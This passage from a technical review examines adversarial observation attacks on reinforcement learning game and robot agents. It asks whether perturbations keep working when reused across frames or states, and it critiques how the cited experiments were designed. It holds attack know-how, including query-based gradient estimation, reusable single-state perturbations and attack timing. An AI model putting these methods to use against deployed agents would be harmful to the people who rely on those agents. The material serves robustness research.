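where p gives the transition probabilities and R the reward. The attacker takes into account both the immediate reward and everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the solution. Finding the best attack on a fixed agent is thus itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

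An attacker who always adds the same η is choosing ŝ = s + η in every state. This is one of the strategies the minimum already covers, so

lowest return under any state-dependent attack ≤ lowest return under any constant attack

at the same budget. Measured against the best state-dependent attack, the retained effect can never exceed 1.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the largest loss of return in any state is at most α times the largest change the attacker can make to the agent's action probabilities, where α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Since no agent can lose more than 200 times the largest reward, the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1% in every state. For a DQN, which either switches action completely or not at all, this means the bound is informative only if the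 attacker cannot flip the action in any state, in which case the agent loses nothing. It therefore cannot be used to calculate the loss from a flip rate of, say, 10%.

### Why a reused perturbation can beat recomputed ones

FGSM and similar methods recompute the perturbation in each state to change the current action, ignoring what comes later. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample showing that this is not always the most harmful attack. In a small grid world, the routes to the reward and the penalty pass through the same square and leave it by the same move. An attacker who diverts the agent from its preferred move in every state keeps it away from the penalty as well as the reward. A reused perturbation that failed to transfer to that square but worked in a later one could therefore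 do more harm.

The gap is large in practice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a neural network by trial and error to choose the perturbations. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the job between one part that learns which way to push the agent's choice and another that computes the perturbation. The table compares attacks of this kind with attacks on the current action, at equal L∞ budgets. The walker's entry in the last column comes from an attack that follows a learned estimate of each action's value.

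| Task | Source | No attack | Random noise | Attack on the current action | Attack guided by later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | Sun, Zheng and colleagues | 21 | 21 | −10 | −21 |
| RoadRunner (DQN) | Sun, Zheng and colleagues | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker | Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Four-legged "ant" | Zhang and colleagues (2021) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |

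In the most striking case, the walker, the attack that changed its actions as much as possible did no more damage than noise, while the value-guided attack cut the reward by four fifths.

The retained effect therefore depends on which attack the reused perturbation is compared with. If a reused perturbation also brought the Pong agent down to a score of −10, its retained effect would be 1 relative to the attack on the current action, but only 31 ÷ 42 = 0.74 relative to the stronger one. The ratio can also exceed 1, as Korkmaz reports for the Atari game JamesBond. Such a ratio would show that the recomputed attack was short-sighted, not that constant perturbations are better in principle.

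A better optimiser doesn't necessarily make an attack more damaging if the attack considers only the current state. Qiaoben and colleagues compared FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and should come closer to the worst perturbation for that state. When both were used to make a DQN's preferred action less likely in Space Invaders, FGSM cut the score from 509 to 80, while ten-step PGD cut it only to 172. These scores are averages over only five episodes, but an agent trained with another algorithm, A2C, also scored higher under PGD than under FGSM in Qbert and BeamRider.

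### Mistakes lead to new states

The formula for lost return adds up the losses in the states the agent visits under attack, which differ from those it visits in normal play. If a perturbation makes the agent miss a turn, the screens that follow may look unlike any in the episode the attacker used to compute that perturbation. A reused perturbation doesn't adapt to these new states, as one recomputed in each state would.

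Suppose a perturbation flips 30% of the agent's actions in the states of normal play but 2% elsewhere. Each flip in normal play takes the agent out of those states, and at every later step it has a 10% chance of returning. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time in normal play, because departures and returns then balance (0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1). The flip rate during the attack is therefore 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2% = 9%, less than a third of the 30% measured on recorded normal play.

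The attack could still do a third of the damage or more. An agent in states it rarely met in training may play badly or get stuck even without further interference from the attacker. The perturbation could also happen to work better in the new states. An attacker could record episodes under the perturbation and refit it to them, although the refitted perturbation would again change which states the agent visits.

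Defences are commonly evaluated by the share of actions that provably stay the same under any perturbation within the budget. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) argues that a high share does not guarantee a high reward, because a single changed action early on can send the agent down an entirely different path. An agent with a low share can also still earn a high reward. One that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 had no provably stable actions in Pong but scored a perfect 21 under a PGD attack. *CROP* (2021) therefore certifies stable actions and total reward separately, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) proves lower bounds on the reward itself.

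### What a sound test of transfer needs

A test of transfer has to compare the perturbation with random noise of the same norm. In the Space Invaders experiment, noise alone lowered the score from 509 to 217, which is 87% of the damage PGD did. A reused perturbation with a retained effect of 0.87 would therefore have been no more harmful than noise in that experiment. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of the Euclidean length of an FGSM perturbation. A fairer control moves each pixel by +ε or −ε at random and keeps that pattern for the whole episode, since the reused perturbation is also fixed. One pattern may be unusually harmful, so the test should include several.

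The reused and recomputed perturbations should come from the same optimiser with the same loss. Otherwise, a difference between attack methods, such as FGSM and PGD, could look like an effect of reuse. A learned attack is also a useful comparison, but it may not be optimal. In the Pong experiment of Sun, Zheng and colleagues, the agent still scored 20 points under the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues, because learning perturbations for a whole image was too hard in the available training time.

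Researchers should report the flip rate alongside the return and measure it on a fixed set of states. During live play, each attack leads the agent to different states, so the attacks' flip rates are not directly comparable. A fixed set recorded from normal play solves this problem but misses the states that only an attacked agent reaches, so a second set from attacked episodes would help.

Testing at a single budget can completely hide the difference between reused and recomputed perturbations. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked the A2C agent in Pong at a budget of 0.008. Every gradient-based attack they tried left a score between −21.0 and −20.8, while random noise left the agent with a perfect 21. Testing at several budgets, starting from one at which even the recomputed attack does little harm, would show how much larger the reused perturbation has to be to cause the same loss.

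Finally, the test episodes must differ from those used to compute the perturbation. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so an agent that always takes its top action can play almost the same episode twice. Random starting positions or occasional random actions would prevent this. There should also be enough episodes to tell the attacks apart. Qiaoben and colleagues averaged across five episodes in their Atari experiments, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues averaged across a thousand.

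## Must the perturbation be recomputed at every time step?

An attacker can save computation by keeping each perturbation for a few steps, or by computing one near the start of an episode and never changing it. Both have worked in experiments, though the second has failed in some tasks.

### Ten frames of Pong

Kos and Song tested reuse over short spans of frames. They trained an A3C agent on Pong, using greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, until it played at its best, then attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001. They compared the usual attack, which computes a new perturbation for every frame, with two attacks that compute one only on every tenth frame. One of these also added the perturbation to the next nine frames, while the other left those frames clean.

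The attack that reused its perturbations was "equally effective" as the original, while the one that left nine in ten frames unperturbed had little effect. Both attacks computed new perturbations equally often, so the extra damage must come from the frames in between, where the agent saw a perturbation computed for an earlier frame. Random noise of up to 0.02, twenty times the budget, hardly affected this agent, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The attack with gaps perturbed about 125 frames per episode, which implies episodes of roughly 1,250 frames. Reuse therefore reduced the gradient computations per episode from about 1,250 to about 125.

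Kos and Song also tried choosing which frames to perturb instead of spacing them evenly. An A3C network estimates future reward, and to disturb the agent when it was close to scoring, the attacker perturbed a frame only if this estimate, computed on the clean frame, was above 1.4. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode, slightly fewer than the evenly spaced one, and was much more effective.

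That finding has held up on other games. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the value-guided attack on six Atari games. Against DQN agents whose weights the attacker knew, it did 88% to 101% as much damage as applying FGSM to every frame. But the attack computed each perturbation for the frame it was added to, so this is evidence about timing and not about reuse. Kos and Song did not combine timing with reuse, for example by computing one perturbation when the value estimate first crosses the threshold and keeping it until the point is over.

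Kos and Song report the reuse result for one game, one agent and one interval, and only as reward curves. A survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), describes reuse as "almost as effective", which is slightly weaker than Kos and Song's wording.

The curves also don't show how much each perturbation weakened before the next one replaced it. Suppose a perturbation's chance of changing the agent's action halves every ten frames. Averaged over a ten-frame cycle, that chance is 75% of what it would be if the perturbation were recomputed at every frame. If it halves every three frames, the average is 44%. Either rate might be enough to make the agent lose nearly every point in Pong, so the score might not reveal the difference.

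### One perturbation for the rest of the episode

Xiao and colleagues reused perturbations for much longer. Their attacker watches the first k frames of an episode without interfering, averages the gradients, and adds the resulting perturbation to every later frame. With FGSM this is

η = ε · sign( (1/k) Σᵢ ∇J(sᵢ) ), summed over the first k states

Xiao and colleagues reasoned that successive frames are highly correlated, so a perturbation that works on early frames should work on later ones. The fullest results are in the 2022 conference version of their paper, where they attacked a DQN agent driving a car in TORCS. The table gives the agent's total reward over the first 500 frames. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels.

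| Perturbation | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 571 | 571 |
| Fixed random noise from frame 10 on | 582 | 584 |
| FGSM, recomputed for every frame | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| FGSM, averaged over the first 10 frames and reused | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| FGSM, averaged over the first 60 frames and reused | 22.6 | 17.9 |

With ten frames, the retained effect is above 0.99 at both budgets. The noise control is unusually good because the noise pattern also stayed fixed. The noise did no harm even at 0.10, where it had a larger norm than the FGSM perturbation at 0.05. Averaging over 60 frames gave a slightly weaker attack, probably only because the car drove undisturbed for longer.

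It is less clear whether the perturbation worked all along the track. The undisturbed car earned an average of 1.14 per frame, so it would earn a total of 8.6 in about eight frames. The attack may have ruined the drive almost at once, while the road still looked much as it did in the first ten frames. After that, the perturbation would only have had to keep a stranded car from recovering. The TORCS reward includes penalties for collisions, so the total does not show exactly when the drive failed. Flip rates at different points along the track would have shown whether the perturbation kept working.

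### Two frames are not enough

Xiao and colleagues also averaged the gradients from only a fifth of the first k frames. They ranked the frames by the variance of the Q-values, which is high when the choice of action matters a lot by the network's estimates. They estimated the gradients by querying the network instead of reading its weights. This made little difference when they used all ten frames, and the reward at ε = 0.05 was 9.4.

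| Frames averaged | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of the first 10, highest variance | 401 | 387 |
| 2 of the first 10, lowest variance | 572 | 526 |
| 12 of the first 60, highest variance | 30 | 23 |
| 12 of the first 60, lowest variance | 303 | 272 |

The shared part of the gradient explains some of this. In the earlier worked example, a fifth of each gradient's squared length is common to all states. A perturbation averaged over ten states then needs 2.6 times the budget of a recomputed one, and a perturbation averaged over two states needs 3.9 times. At a budget between these, a perturbation averaged over ten states would succeed but one averaged over two would fail.

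Doubling the budget did not rescue the two-frame attack, although that model implies it should have. In the model, an average over two states needs at most √5, or about 2.2, times the budget of an average over ten to have the same effect, however small the shared part is. In TORCS, the ten-frame attack was devastating at a budget of 0.05, while the better of the two-frame attacks still left the car with 387 points at 0.10. The two frames seem to have pushed the agent in a direction that did little harm later, and a larger perturbation in that direction did not help.

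One possible reason is the query-based attack's loss, which pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value in each frame. If all the Q-values are nearly equal, the lowest-ranked action is almost arbitrary, and making the agent take it later may be harmless. This would fit the results for 60 frames, where both selections contained 12 frames but the low-variance selection did far worse.

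Xiao and colleagues support their choice of frames with a proof that attacking a state with a higher variance lowers the return more. The proof covers perturbing that state itself, not adding a perturbation computed there to other states. It also assumes, in effect, that the wrong action lowers the return more in the high-variance state. The experiment is therefore better evidence, but its scores have no error bars, and the car scored up to 604 with harmless noise, so differences of 30 points may be due to chance.

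### From no effect to nearly the full effect

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Pong, Enduro (an Atari racing game), and the simulated cheetah and hopper. The cheetah and hopper agents receive body measurements instead of pixels and output continuous joint forces, so a perturbation shifts their action by some amount instead of switching it to a different one. The reused perturbation came from the 12 highest-variance frames among the first 60. The last column below shows the retained effect, calculated from their scores with their recomputed query-based attack as the reference.

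| Task | ε | No attack | Recomputed | Reused | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −13 | −9 | 0.79 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6 | −13 | −9 | 0.79 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 27 | 0.39 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Cheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 6,174 | 8,264 | 0.00 |
| Cheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 1,274 | 1,498 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,731 | 1,844 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,711 | 1,719 | 0.99 |
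| TORCS | 0.05 | 571 | 12 | 29 | 0.97 |
| TORCS | 0.10 | 571 | 15 | 28 | 0.98 |

The cheetah shows most clearly that the answer can depend on the budget. At 0.005, recomputed perturbations reduced its reward by a quarter, while the reused one did not reduce it at all. At 0.01, the reused perturbation did almost as much damage as the recomputed ones. Enduro shows the same pattern more weakly. We would expect this pattern if a reused perturbation is poorly aligned with the gradient and so needs a larger budget to have any effect.

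The hopper's high ratios are less informative because it scored between 1,687 and 1,844 under every observation attack in the comparison, at either budget. It may well have fallen at about the same moment each time, in which case any large enough disturbance would have produced a similar score.

The comparison is also biased against reusing a perturbation, because the attacker did nothing for the first 60 of the 500 frames. In Pong, if points came at a steady rate, 60 undisturbed frames followed by 440 frames of a fully effective attack would give a score of about −10.7. The undisturbed frames would therefore account for more than half of the gap between −13 and −9. The same calculation for Enduro gives about 7 points, so the undisturbed frames explain little of the 27 points that the agent kept at the smaller budget.

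The reused perturbation also came from a coarser estimate of the gradient, which sampled only some of the pixels. In TORCS, this did not matter, since the full estimate from the same 12 frames left a reward of 30 and the coarse one left 29. It may have mattered more elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues tabulate random noise only for TORCS, so for the other four tasks we can't tell how much of the damage any fixed pattern would have done.

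The best number of frames also varied. The 2019 version of the paper reports that ten were enough for a strong attack in Pong, whereas in Enduro 160 worked better than 10 or 60, even though the attacker had to let almost a third of the 500 frames pass before attacking. Successive frames are similar, so ten neighbouring frames may contain little more information than two or three independent ones, and a longer stretch of road gives a better average. Xiao and colleagues conclude that at least one k works reasonably well in each environment, but a real attacker would have to know in advance which k that is.

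### The cost of recomputing

The savings are greatest for a black-box attacker who can query the network but not read its weights. To estimate the gradient, this attacker changes one pixel at a time, slightly up and then slightly down, and compares the network's outputs. The estimate for pixel i is

[J(s + δeᵢ) − J(s − δeᵢ)] ÷ 2δ

where eᵢ is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. For one image of 84 by 84 pixels, this takes 2 × 7,056 = 14,112 queries. An agent that makes 15 decisions per second would have to answer more than 200,000 queries per second for the attack to keep up.

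Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by sampling. They started with random pixels, kept those with large gradients and then tested their neighbours, since large gradients tend to cluster. One hundred rounds took about 5,900 queries per frame. Doing this for 12 frames takes about 71,000 queries, compared with about 7 million for a full estimate on each of 500 frames.

The reused perturbation worked well only with the better gradient estimate, though. With 40 rounds, or about 3,500 queries per image, the recomputed attack cut the TORCS reward to 43 at ε = 0.05, while the reused one only cut it to 334. With 100 rounds, the reused attack cut it to 29. A reused perturbation is probably already less aligned with the current gradient, so errors in the estimate weaken it more.

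An attacker who has the weights gains much less from reusing a perturbation. Tekgul and colleagues report that earlier attacks take about 1.8 milliseconds per perturbation, while adding a stored one takes 0.027 milliseconds. FGSM took 5.3 milliseconds in Pong when He and colleagues measured it. A console running at 60 frames per second leaves 16.7 milliseconds between frames, so all of these are fast enough. Recomputing becomes a problem when the optimiser is slower, the network is larger or the attacker cannot intercept the frame before the agent acts.

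Tekgul and colleagues also point out that the attack of Xiao and colleagues must start over in each episode, that its strength varies with how the agent plays, and that the attacker has to freeze the game to compute the perturbation. The last objection is weaker for a white-box attacker, who could add one gradient per frame to the running average without stopping the game. An attacker who needs 5,900 queries per image can hardly avoid freezing it. Tekgul and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the perturbation before the episode starts.

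### Perturbations that change slowly

There are intermediate options between keeping a perturbation fixed and computing each one independently. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit how far the perturbation may move from one step to the next:

‖ηₜ₊₁ − ηₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

This limit, ε̄, is in addition to the usual budget ε. If ε̄ is zero, the attacker has to use the same perturbation throughout. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, it has no effect, because no two allowed perturbations are more than 2ε apart. Liang and colleagues usually set it to ε/5, so reversing a full-strength perturbation takes ten steps.

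Adversaries were trained under different limits against simulated robots that had been trained to resist attacks. A limit close to zero weakened the attack. Against WocaR-PPO, until then the strongest defence of this kind, the attack did the most harm at a limit of about 0.02 and was weaker at looser limits.

Loosening a limit can't weaken the best possible attack, because everything allowed before is still allowed. The weaker results under loose limits must therefore come from the adversary's training, which had a larger space to search. The weak results when the limit is near zero do not prove that all fixed perturbations are ineffective. The adversary's later choices then change almost nothing, so it must learn by trial and error to find, at the first step, a perturbation that will work for the whole episode. The experiment shows that an attacker can do great damage without changing the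 perturbation much from one step to the next.

Liang and colleagues also suggest that consistency could help the attacker because a robot that is always pushed the same way may have more trouble keeping its balance than one pushed left and right in turn. Under these attacks, the WocaR agents tended to fall to one side. If this explanation is right, a reused perturbation that shifts each action only a little could do more harm than stronger ones that partly cancel out.

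In a variant, the limit applied to the average of the last ten perturbations. Even the agents that Liang and colleagues trained against slowly changing attacks lost 18% to 28% of their normal reward on the hopper, walker and cheetah. *TCRL* (2026) uses a limit that grows at each step in proportion to the size of the last perturbation. That attack nearly reuses the same perturbation at first but can later change it freely, so its results would be weak evidence of how long a perturbation keeps working.

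He and colleagues link perturbations differently. Their attacker is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, which produces a new perturbation at every step based on the current state and earlier states, actions and perturbations. Against a DQN agent in Breakout, it cut the score from 356 to 7, while FGSM cut it to 34. In Pong, both attacks left the score close to −21. The transformer also learns which perturbations will reduce later reward, so we cannot attribute its advantage in Breakout to the link with earlier perturbations.

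Two other tests by He and colleagues bear more directly on whether perturbations go stale. Their transformer processes the past through several windows, each twice as long as the one before, and in most environments it worked best when the shortest window covered about five steps. When they replaced these windows with ordinary attention, the attack became weaker in most tests. For example, a simulated humanoid's reward under attack was 26 instead of 6. They think ordinary attention gave too much weight to past patterns and too little to the current state at critical moments. This suggests that a good perturbation has to follow the current state. However, the five steps are how much history was useful for computing a new perturbation, not how long an old one lasted.

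An attacker can also use an old perturbation as the starting point for a new one. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) does this against systems that share what their sensors detect, which are not reinforcement learning agents. At each time step, the attacker shifts the previous perturbation to compensate for the attacker's own movement, then improves it with a single gradient step. In a game with a scrolling background, a similar shift might keep a perturbation aligned with the scenery, though not with objects that move on their own. One attack in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) uses several optimisation steps to compute a separate perturbation for every observation. If the previous perturbation still works fairly well, much of that computation is unnecessary.

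### How fast does a perturbation go stale?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how the flip rate changes with the lag τ when a perturbation computed at step t is added to the state at step t + τ. Kos and Song tested one mixture of lags, from zero to nine frames. Xiao and colleagues tested lags of up to about 490 frames but combined them all into a single total.

The worked example can be extended to show what such a plot might look like. Let ρ(τ) be the cosine between the state-specific parts of two gradients that are τ steps apart. The cosine between the full gradients is then

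0.2 + 0.8ρ(τ)

ρ starts at 1 and falls as the scene changes, but it levels off at 0.2 because the shared part does not change over time. On this account, reuse over ten frames in Pong could work because ρ was still high, and reuse over hundreds of frames in TORCS could work because the shared part was enough at that budget. For the cheetah at a budget of 0.005, the shared part would not have been enough. Plotting flip rates at several budgets could separate the two effects, since a small budget would show the early decline and a larger one would show the level that remains.

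How long a perturbation stays effective may depend more on how the state changes than on how much time passes. In Pong, the agent's preferred action can change within a frame or two when the ball bounces off the paddle, but may change little for much longer while the ball crosses an empty screen. A white-box attacker could run the network on the current state with and without the old perturbation, and compute a new one only if the old one no longer changes the action. The time between recomputations would then show how long each perturbation stays effective.

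## Does a perturbation taken from a single state work in the rest of the game?

Xiao and colleagues took their fixed perturbations from the same episode in which they used them, and averaging two frames worked much worse than averaging ten. In 2022, Korkmaz tested a harder case, in which the attacker calculates a perturbation from one random state of an Atari episode and adds it to every state of a different episode. With one method of calculating the perturbation, in five of the six games this did at least as much damage as recomputing it at every step. With another method, this was true in only two games, and in BankHeist the perturbation did hardly more damage than random noise.

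### The set-up

Korkmaz trained double deep Q-networks (DDQN), a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating action values, on BankHeist, RoadRunner, JamesBond, CrazyClimber, TimePilot and Pong. Two methods from image classification supply the perturbations. The Carlini-Wagner method (C&W) searches for the smallest change η that makes the agent choose a different action. It does this by minimising

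c · J(s + η) + ‖η‖₂²

where J is a cost that falls as the agent gets closer to switching, and c sets how much this counts against the size of the change. The elastic-net method (ENR) adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes:

c · J(s + η) + λ₁‖η‖₁ + λ₂‖η‖₂²

With this penalty, very small changes to a pixel are often not worth their cost, so the perturbation alters fewer pixels, each by more.

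Korkmaz keeps only the direction of η and sets its length to a fixed budget ε. In each state s′ of the new episode, the network receives

s′ + ε · η ÷ ‖η‖₂

The recomputed attack uses the same ε but finds a new η in every state. Korkmaz chose ε so that Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length had little effect on the score.

To compare games with very different scoring, Korkmaz reports each attack's impact, which is 0 if the attack does no damage and 1 if it does as much damage as making the agent take the worst action in every state.

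### Results in six games

Each figure in the table is an average over ten episodes.

| Game | Noise | ENR, recomputed | ENR, one state | C&W, recomputed | C&W, one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.118 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.876 | 0.649 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.646 | 0.956 |
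| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.334 | 0.228 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With ENR, a perturbation from one random state had an impact above 0.5 in every game, while the impact of noise of the same length never exceeded 0.08. In BankHeist, RoadRunner and CrazyClimber, the single-state perturbation did more damage than the recomputed attack, by about three standard errors or more. TimePilot was the exception, with the impact falling from 0.815 for the recomputed attack to 0.517 for the single-state perturbation, a retained effect of 0.63.

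The C&W results are much more mixed. In CrazyClimber, reusing the perturbation raised the impact from 0.646 to 0.956. In RoadRunner, the reused perturbation kept about three quarters of the damage. In TimePilot it kept about two thirds, but the standard errors are about 0.1, so the true share could be close to all or close to none. In BankHeist, the impact fell from 0.694 to 0.118. Noise alone had an impact of 0.078, and the difference between 0.118 and 0.078 is smaller than its standard error. We can't learn much about C&W from JamesBond or Pong, because in JamesBond even the recomputed attack did no more damage than noise, and in Pong both attacks pushed the score to its minimum.

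In BankHeist, the sparse perturbation transferred between states but the spread-out one did not, so we can't say in general whether perturbations transfer in this game, even at a single budget.

Korkmaz notes that ENR is the more consistent method but doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that some pixels matter in nearly every state because they show something that never moves. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much worse the agent's resulting choice was, as estimated by the network. In BankHeist, the normally trained agent was sensitive to changes at the fuel gauge. In RoadRunner, the sensitive rows were in a part of the screen that the agent can't reach. A sparse perturbation that happens to change such pixels could work wherever the agent is, while C&W may concentrate much of its perturbation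 on pixels that matter only in the current scene. Nobody seems to have checked where the ENR perturbations lie.

Ten episodes are enough to show differences as large as the one in BankHeist, but Korkmaz does not say whether each episode used a new random state. If all ten used the same perturbation, the standard errors reflect only how much the episodes differed, and a perturbation from another state might have given a very different result. Even if there were ten perturbations, the average does not show how much their effects varied. An average impact of 0.5 could mean that every state yields a perturbation with an impact of about 0.5, or that half of the states yield one with an impact near 1 and the other half one with an impact near 0.

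All the agents were also DDQN variants. Korkmaz took the perturbation from one of four versions of the network and added it to all four. The impact was 1.0 every time, but this test used only Pong, where almost any perturbation other than noise has an impact near 1. The results may not hold for agents that learn action probabilities directly, such as the A3C agent that Kos and Song attacked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Directions Across MDPs* (2022) presents the same study again, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

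### Harmless noise does not mean a small budget

Korkmaz's choice of ε shows that not every change of that length ruins the agent, but it doesn't show that ε was small for an adversarial perturbation. In the earlier worked example, a random perturbation typically had to be 84 times as long as a recomputed one to change the agent's action. An attacker could therefore use a perturbation 20 times as long as necessary, and random noise of that length would still be harmless. A perturbation that long would work in a new state even if its cosine with the gradient there were only 0.05.

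Korkmaz set out to test whether a direction from one state can be far more harmful than a random one in other states, and the results show that it can. Because Korkmaz tested only one budget and does not give the value of ε for any game, we can't tell whether a perturbation barely large enough to work in its own state would also work elsewhere.

The noise is also a less suitable control for ENR than for C&W. Gaussian noise of length 1 typically changes each of the 28,224 inputs in an Atari stack by about 0.006. A sparse perturbation of the same length that covers 100 inputs changes each by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. A few changes of that size might resemble a ball or an enemy to the network. A better control would randomly shuffle the perturbation's values among the pixels. If the shuffled version did as much damage, the harm would come from sparse, strong changes in general, and the direction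 found in the original state would hardly matter.

Korkmaz's results across games make this control more important. ENR perturbations computed in a different game had an impact of 0.910 in JamesBond and 0.946 in Pong. The JamesBond figure was higher than the impact of perturbations computed in JamesBond itself. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the study, reports no correlation between how similar two games look and how well perturbations transfer between them.

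Korkmaz concludes that agents learn the same fragile patterns in different games. Each agent may instead be sensitive in so many directions that a perturbation from almost any source will push along one of them. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) provides some support for this second explanation. In all five games tested, shifting the whole picture by one to four pixels in total did at least as much damage as recomputed C&W perturbations. A shift requires no knowledge of the agent or its current state, though it isn't a fixed perturbation, because the pixels it changes depend on the picture.

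If sensitive directions are that common, perturbations calculated in two states could differ a lot and each still work in both states. He et al. argue that attacks guided by later reward produce perturbations only weakly correlated with the previous ones. This doesn't show that the previous perturbations had stopped working, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Korkmaz's findings.

### Pushing the agent towards one action

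In JamesBond, the ENR perturbation from a single state had an impact of 0.612, compared with 0.098 for the recomputed attack. According to Korkmaz, this is because the recomputed perturbations made the agent choose different actions from state to state, while the reused one kept pushing it towards action 12. The player has to jump over obstacles to survive, and repeating action 12 prevents it from jumping far enough.

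The retained effect is 0.612 ÷ 0.098 = 6.2, but this ratio is large mostly because the recomputed attack is weak. Its impact of 0.098 is not clearly above that of noise, given standard errors of about 0.05. ENR and C&W look for the smallest change that produces any other action. The network will often rate that action almost as highly as the original, so switching to it may barely lower the score. In the 2023 study, Korkmaz measured an impact of 0.451 for recomputed C&W perturbations in JamesBond, against 0.038 a year earlier. The later study calculates impact differently, from a fixed minimum score for each game, and may have used another budget. Its estimate also has a large standard error of 0.231. Still, a ratio based on such an unstable baseline is unreliable. The more reliable finding is that the single-state perturbation had an impact of 0.612, compared with 0.038 for noise.

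CrazyClimber's impact was high because the constant push towards one action left the agent stuck in one state, where almost any other action would probably have freed it. This fits the very small standard errors, 0.002 for ENR and 0.003 for C&W. But it makes CrazyClimber weaker evidence of transfer than its impact of 0.980 suggests, because once the agent is stuck, the perturbation only has to keep working in that one state.

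To measure these pushes, Korkmaz recorded the action the agent took at each step under attack and the action it would have taken without the perturbation. The table shows the impact of the single-state ENR perturbation and how many of the changed actions became the favoured one.

| Game | Favoured action | Share of changed actions | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 70.8% | 0.980 |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38.0% | 0.764 |
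| JamesBond | 12 | 34.5% | 0.612 |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12, both of which move left | 27.9% | 0.961 |
| TimePilot | 1 | 18.5% | 0.517 |

RoadRunner has 18 actions, so if the changes were spread evenly over the alternatives, its two leftward actions would get about 12%, but they get more than twice that. The push and the impact are both weakest in TimePilot. In JamesBond, just over a third of the changed actions became action 12. That may be enough to ruin most jumps, but Korkmaz's statement that the perturbation "consistently shifts all actions towards action 12" is too strong.

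We also can't tell from these percentages in how many states the perturbation worked, because Korkmaz divides by the total share of changed actions but does not report that total. A figure of 34.5% could describe a perturbation that changes nearly every action or one that changes one in twenty.

Korkmaz also compared normal and attacked episodes by the actions the agent would have preferred without the perturbation. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the two distributions of actions were similar, which suggests that the attacked agent still met much the same kinds of situation. The damage in these three games is the best evidence that a perturbation from one state works across a range of ordinary states. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the distributions differed a lot. The attack had probably led the agent into unusual states, and some of the damage may have come from its poor play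 in those states.

When a perturbation pushes the agent from many different actions towards a single one, Korkmaz treats this as evidence that the perturbation contains a non-robust feature, a faint pattern that the agent uses as a reason to take that action. But a perturbation could contain such a feature without favouring any action overall, because the same pattern might lead to different actions in different states.

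### The proof for linear policies

Korkmaz also proves that such directions exist in a linear policy, where each action a has a weight vector w_a and the agent takes the action with the highest score w_a · s. The proof concerns a harmful action b and makes four assumptions:

- The weight vectors of different actions do not overlap too much. The dot product of any two is less than α times the smaller of their squared lengths, for some α below 1.
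- No weight vector is more than β times as long as another.
- Much of the reward comes from a set of states in which the best action earns 1 and b often earns 0.
- In those states, the best action's lead over every other action is between m₁ and m₂, both positive.

Now add k · w_b to every state, with

k = 2m₂ ÷ [(1 − α)‖w_b‖²]

This raises b's score by k‖w_b‖² and every other action's score by less than αk‖w_b‖², so b gains more than (1 − α)k‖w_b‖² = 2m₂ on each of them. Because b was behind by less than m₂, it now has the highest score in all of these states, and the agent loses the reward wherever b earns nothing.

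A random vector of the same length has almost no effect if the state has many dimensions, because it is nearly perpendicular to every weight vector. It typically changes an action's lead by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. With enough dimensions, the chance that it overcomes even the smallest lead, m₁, becomes exponentially small.

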